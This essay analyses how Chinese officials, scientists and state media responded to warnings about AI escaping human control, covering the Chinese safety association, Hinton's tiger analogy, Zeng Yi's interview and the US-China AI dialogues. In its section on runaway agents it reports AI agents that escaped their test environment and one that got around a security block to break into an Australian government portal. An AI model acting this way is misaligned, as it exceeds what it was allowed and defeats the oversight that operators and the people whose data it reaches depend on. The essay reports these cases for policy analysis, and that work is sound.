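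Direct figures exist only for scientists. The estimate that about a quarter of them deny the risk comes from the 28% of eminent scientists who saw none in 2021. The true share may have been higher, because people who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer Zeng's survey. Evidence since then, including the attack on Hugging Face, should have lowered it. Many more scientists probably accept the risk but consider it distant. The figure for the development-first view is close to a guess, since no researcher has asked scientists to compare the danger of AI with the danger of falling behind, and several of the best-known scientists refuse to rank the two.

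Counting the people who hold the view also leaves out how much influence each of them has. A handful of scientists advise the leadership, and their opinions may matter more than those of a thousand engineers. When Sheehan wrote in 2024, Gao Wen was the only scientist who had led a Politburo study session on AI, and he has both warned of catastrophe and put development first.

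## How the view affects the reception of warnings about losing control

Gao Wen is one of several influential people in China who take the danger of AI seriously and still put development first. When warned that AI may escape human control, such people can respond in four ways. They can reject the warning outright, as Zhou Hongyi did in 2023. They can agree that people must stay in control but change nothing. They can reinterpret the warning as something the Party already worries about, such as foreign threats or unsteady development. Or they can act on it, which means giving up some money, time, secrecy or freedom.

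Translating warnings into the terms of national security or development is the hardest of these to judge, because it sometimes helps. An official with no budget for superintelligence may have a large one for national security, and Zeng Yi was able to defend the pause letter in Global Times by arguing that controlling risks keeps development steady. But the translated warning can leave out the original danger. One check is whether the resulting measure would stop a model that disobeyed its developers. Running AI agents in isolated containers might stop such a model, but buying Chinese chips would not.

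A Chinese-language broadcast for viewers at home is better evidence than an English article for foreigners of what officials want their own people to believe. Some statements, such as a premier's speech at an international conference in Shanghai, are meant for both audiences.

### An institute with two names

The China AI Safety and Development Association debuted publicly in February 2025, at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) traced its origins using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents.

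In November 2023 the British and American governments announced AI safety institutes, public bodies that test models for dangerous abilities. Some Chinese scientists wanted China to follow their example. Several of them said so at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's conference in June 2024, in reply to Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then set up institutes, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a national one. The government eventually backed a coalition of existing institutions, so it did not have to choose between the rival groups.

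The coalition's English name puts safety first. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络 ("China AI Development and Safety Research Network"), puts development first, as the Party's principle does. *Anquan*, the word for safety, also means security, so a Chinese official can read the name as "development and security". The order of two nouns is thin evidence, especially since Zeng had already shown a slide with development first at the United Nations in September 2024, but each name suited its audience.

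The Association's work is also directed abroad. Singer and colleagues found few signs that it would test models at home, as the British and American institutes do. Some of its members, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, do run tests, which range from whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals to whether its answers harm China's image. The most surprising member is an industry ministry research center with little connection to AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to represent development and balance the safety researchers.

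Founding the Association was a form of action, but it put no new requirements on any Chinese developer. Singer and colleagues concluded that the government supported it mainly because China wanted to take part in global discussions.

The Association's focus on catastrophic risk doesn't fit that explanation well. By the time of the Paris summit, other governments had become less interested in such risks. France and India had announced their own institutes a month earlier, and neither had discussed whether advanced AI might be hard to control. A government that wanted only to join in could have copied them. The Association probably focused on catastrophic risk because founders such as Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng had warned about it for years. Yao had told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". The founders and the government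 could have wanted the same institution for different reasons.

### Hinton's tiger cub

Singer and colleagues expected the World AI Conference in July 2025 to be an early test of how seriously China's top leaders would take the risks of the most advanced AI, and whether any concrete commitments would follow.

Geoffrey Hinton spoke there on 26 July, the day the conference opened, and compared humanity's situation to keeping "a very cute tiger cub as a pet". The owner survives only if he can train the cub not to kill him when it grows up. Because a tiger has to be trained while it is small, the comparison is a reply to the claim that it is too early to worry.

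None of the officials Bailey and Lin quoted contradicted Hinton. Premier Li Qiang acknowledged the risks in his opening speech the same day. He also announced a new Chinese-led organisation for international cooperation on AI, probably with headquarters in Shanghai, and said China would share its advances with developing countries. At a later meeting Ma Zhaoxu, a vice foreign minister, warned against "unilateralism and protectionism". Li's speech shows what the leadership wanted to say when the danger was a prominent subject, though it was hardly a direct reply to Hinton. He talked mostly about who should share in AI and who should help govern it. Bailey and Lin reported no promise to test or limit the most powerful models.

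These replies seem to accept the warning in words, but they are weak evidence of how it was received in China. Li and Ma were speaking partly to foreigners, as was Dong Ting when, in China Daily, she used Hinton's lecture to ask why countries don't cooperate.

In October 2026, Chinese state television broadcast a version of Hinton's argument in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), an edition of China Central Television's programme World Weekly. Hinton said that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent nuclear war at the height of the Cold War because neither wanted it, and that no country wants AI to take over either.

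Zhou also used a tiger comparison that month, saying that an escaped tiger endangers its owner but an escaped mouse does not. Whether or not he had Hinton in mind, his comparison leads to a different conclusion from Hinton's. Zhou's animals stay the same size, so the sensible policy is to work out which ones are dangerous and guard those. Hinton's animal is harmless now but dangerous later, and nobody can tell how dangerous it will be by looking at it today.

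### The call for a ban and Zeng's interview

Yao, Zhang Yaqin and Zhipu's Zhang Peng signed the October 2025 statement, which went further than Hinton by calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Such a ban is harder to accept in words alone than a general call for care, even if it has little effect on a Chinese company for now.

The state press covered the subject within a few months. Peng Fei, a commentator at People's Daily, interviewed Zeng about it, and China Daily published excerpts in English on 13 February 2026 under the headline "Better slow than sorry". The editors neutrally summarised the statement as a call for a temporary prohibition that some scientists supported, and added the usual disclaimer that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's.

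Zeng told Peng that safety must come first in developing superintelligence. That goes further than the official principle, which gives development and *anquan* equal weight. He also directly rejected the development-first view, saying that developers should not lower a model's guardrails out of fear that the guardrails will make it less capable.

Developers now teach a model human values largely by having people judge its answers and training it towards the ones they prefer. Zeng expected this to fail with a superintelligence, because people might not understand its thinking. He hoped such a machine could develop empathy and a moral sense of its own. He also wanted an effective international institution to oversee AI, and said countries with advanced AI had a greater duty to prevent its reckless development.

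Near the end, he used official language to praise China's Global AI Governance Initiative and its emphasis on coordinating development and safety. Then he said that it was better to slow down a little than to risk something irreversible. He translated the warning well, because the official phrases made his argument easier to publish without obscuring the danger.

But Zeng's argument was also easy for officials to accept. He described superintelligence as a lifelike entity with its own consciousness, and a manager who trains language models may reasonably feel that he is not building one. In the published excerpts, Zeng addressed humanity and advanced countries, and named no Chinese company or regulator. Such a manager could therefore agree with him completely and continue training models.

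The interviewer worked for the Party's newspaper, which suggests that people there considered the subject fit for domestic discussion, but doesn't show that the Party's leaders agreed with Zeng.

### Runaway agents on state television

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was a different kind of warning because it had already happened. The World Weekly edition that quoted Hinton, published on 5 October, described how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and built their own network.

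The programme's reporters gave more space to a second case, in Australia. In June an OpenAI agent collecting medical data ran into a security block. It found a way around the block by itself, entered a data portal belonging to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, took internal files and tried to write to the server. OpenAI noticed this only during a review in August and told the Australian government by email on 10 September. The reporters called this the first time an AI had broken into a government's systems on its own.

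The state television reporters took the warning seriously. They wrote of "survival risk" (生存风险) and said the threat from AI was comparable to nuclear weapons in several respects and might be harder to handle. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai had warned in 2025 that the nuclear comparison encourages fear and Cold War thinking, and state television was now presenting it to a mass audience.

But the failures it described were American. Besides OpenAI's agents, the reporters covered a CNN story that an American military chatbot had wrongly reported that a merchant ship was carrying nuclear material. Forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer checked the report. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, appeared in the programme promising an "AI-first" fighting force. The reporters also said that anxiety about an AI doomsday hung over American society.

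A Chinese viewer could conclude that AI agents are dangerous, so China needs to test its own, or that American AI is dangerous, so China needs to rely on its own. The second lesson is an argument for developing faster. Hinton's appearance supports the first, but most of the examples make the second easier to draw.

Other Chinese-language coverage left out the danger of losing control almost entirely. Four days earlier, a commentator discussed the new AI dialogue with the United States in China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (roughly "Promoting the healthy and orderly development of global AI together", 2026). He named four risks: disinformation, leaks of personal data, biased algorithms and malicious use. He did not list agents that ignore their instructions, although hundreds of them had attacked a company less than three months before. He also suggested that the two governments discuss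 whether systems are secure and controllable, and how to handle sudden hazards, but an official could read that as referring to runaway agents or to almost any other problem with AI.

So two state outlets treated the subject quite differently within a week, which makes it unlikely that the authorities had imposed a single line.

The clearest corporate response from this period is Zhou's October conversation, in which he recommended more AI as the remedy for loss of control. This remedy is also a fairly good translation by the test above, because a program that can shut down a misbehaving agent addresses the danger. It does not require anyone to slow down. But Zhou sells security products, and the heads of other Chinese AI companies have less reason to focus on break-ins.

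### Amodei's call to slow down

Outright rejection of warnings about losing control was most common after Dario Amodei asked the industry in September 2026 to slow down, as in the replies from Chinese state media and Gao.

Amodei's warning came with a request for tighter chip controls, which even a Chinese government that put safety above everything else might have rejected. The reaction is therefore weak evidence that people who put development first would have dismissed the warning on its own.

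The London declaration of April 2026 gives a rough idea of how a call for delays is received in China when no chip embargo comes with it. Its signatories, including Yao and Zhang Yaqin, also wanted legally required delays, but they asked the same of both countries. Tsinghua, a leading state university, announced the declaration on its own website. This is limited evidence of the government's view, since a university doesn't speak for the government and Tsinghua was publicising its own professors.

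Rejecting Amodei's plan didn't mean denying the danger. Gao still wanted some restrictions, and Gong Ke, at the same forum, wanted a law on reporting incidents. Much of the harshest criticism appeared in English, in newspapers that foreigners read, while Zhou still called the danger real when he criticised the American laboratories in Chinese a few weeks later. This suggests that Chinese concern about control isn't mainly a show for foreigners, since one would then expect the English statements to be the more worried ones.

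### A dialogue inside the trade talks

Chinese and American officials also began talking about AI again that September. They had previously held talks in Geneva in May 2024, and in November 2024 the two countries' leaders agreed that people, not AI, must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In May 2026 Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed to hold government talks on AI.

The talks took place during the eighth round of trade negotiations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported them on 21 September. Three days later, Commerce Ministry spokesman He Yadong called them the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). He mentioned them in a single sentence, after a list of tariff cuts, trade councils and extended agreements. Yicai's Chinese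 version of his remarks was much the same, and he does not mention risk in either report.

Two days later, after Xi's state visit to Washington had ended, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that China and the United States would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another round in November, and would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported that Beijing then described the dialogue as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, and Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that it was willing to keep up exchanges. For the audience at home, World Weekly called the incident channel an important breakthrough and compared it to the hotline that Moscow and Washington set up in 1963, after the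 Cuban missile crisis.

The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but China's state news agency, Xinhua, called it "artificial intelligence". Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so American reports of "superintelligence" talks don't mean that the two countries discussed machines far more capable than people.

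Two trade negotiators, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the first AI dialogue, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網. This may have been the most convenient arrangement, since the two men were already meeting regularly and had their leaders' attention. It also means that AI safety is negotiated alongside tariffs, farm exports and chips, so either side could treat a safety measure as something to trade.

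The incident channel comes closest to action, because using it means telling a rival about an accident, which is embarrassing and may reveal what a country's models can do. Its usefulness depends on domestic reporting, since the Chinese and American governments can only pass on what they know. OpenAI took until September to tell Australia about a break-in in June. Gong's proposed reporting law would help the Chinese government learn about incidents.

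It is unclear whether the channel is working. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told World Weekly that as far as he knew it was already operating. Yet at a New York dinner on 11 November, Bessent still said he hoped to build a channel for reporting risks and to compare standards for testing large models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a report from the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke at the dinner. In Phoenix's account, he mentioned technology, trade and culture as areas for more cooperation but did not raise AI risk.

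### What happened in November

Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). He said AI was also not to carry out major military actions by itself. That would greatly extend the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons.

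The Chinese account was broader, because it also covered civilian AI, but vaguer, because it included no rule about what a machine may do. Xinhua reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to prevent AI's security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

Neither government put the military agreement in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He said that unless governments define which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendations. An army could then involve a person in every decision, but that person might simply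 follow the recommendation.

Trump was just as vague. He told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least some minimal limits on AI, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions (張, 2026, *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*). Acceptance in words is evidently not unique to China. We would expect it from any government that wants AI quickly and also wants people to feel safe, and Washington has its own version of the development-first view.

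The formal dialogue was separate from the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen, which counts only loosely as the promised November exchange. Both sides had confirmed the dialogue for 27 November, according to 聯合新聞網, and their teams had been working on the agenda, topics and list of participants. It remains unclear whether the dialogue took place, and there is no known Chinese statement about its results.

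The dispute over chips continued throughout. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described new friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips, and Bessent said the restrictions would stay. On 1 December the Chinese Commerce Ministry accused Washington of trying to suppress China's AI industry. According to 聯合新聞網, a ministry spokesman pointed to rules on advanced chips and on renting computing power abroad, and to sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups accused of stealing trade secrets. He was responding to an American warning about the risks of doing business in China, and his complaint concerned restrictions on computing power, not warnings of losing control. Beijing can therefore accuse Washington of containment and hold a safety dialogue in the same month without contradicting itself. But the complaint also gives officials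 a reason to treat any new limit as one more restriction.

### A seat at the table

China's leaders may talk about human control mainly because they want to help write the world's rules for AI, whatever they believe about the danger. This is Singer and colleagues' main explanation for the government's support of the Association, and much of what came later fits it. Li used the 2025 conference to announce an international organisation under Chinese leadership. A year later in Shanghai, Xi called for a "symphony of international cooperation" instead of a solo by one country, and warned that unequal access to AI could create new injustices, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He also proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. In October 2026 the foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that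 China and the United States should do more than guard against risks and should discuss global rules and standards (Global Times' *China's top diplomat calls for China-US joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026)).

American policy makes this role more attractive. Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. If Washington doesn't want to lead in writing global rules, Beijing can gain influence just by attending and sounding responsible.

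Officials also warn about losing control at home, which suggests that the warnings are not meant only for foreigners. Xi raised it at a Politburo session in January 2026, six months before he mentioned it at the Shanghai conference. In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee told companies to be cautious with models that can copy or modify themselves, in a technical document that few foreigners would read. State television explained the Hugging Face attack to Chinese viewers, although the story was also useful for making America look reckless.

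The two motives can also coexist. A Chinese government that believed AI might escape control would want a say in the rules, because a foreign system could harm China too.

China's lack of precautions that would significantly slow development doesn't show whether its government sincerely fears losing control of AI or only wants influence. A government that wanted only influence would avoid such precautions, but so would one that feared losing control and still put development first. Precautions that barely slow development and that foreigners never notice should be more revealing. A government that feared losing control would adopt them to reduce the danger, while one interested only in influence would have no reason to. The 2024 instruction on self-copying models is only slight evidence of real concern because it is so vague. Better evidence would be a rule requiring developers to test every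 agent for attempts to get around its restrictions and to report the results only to Chinese regulators.
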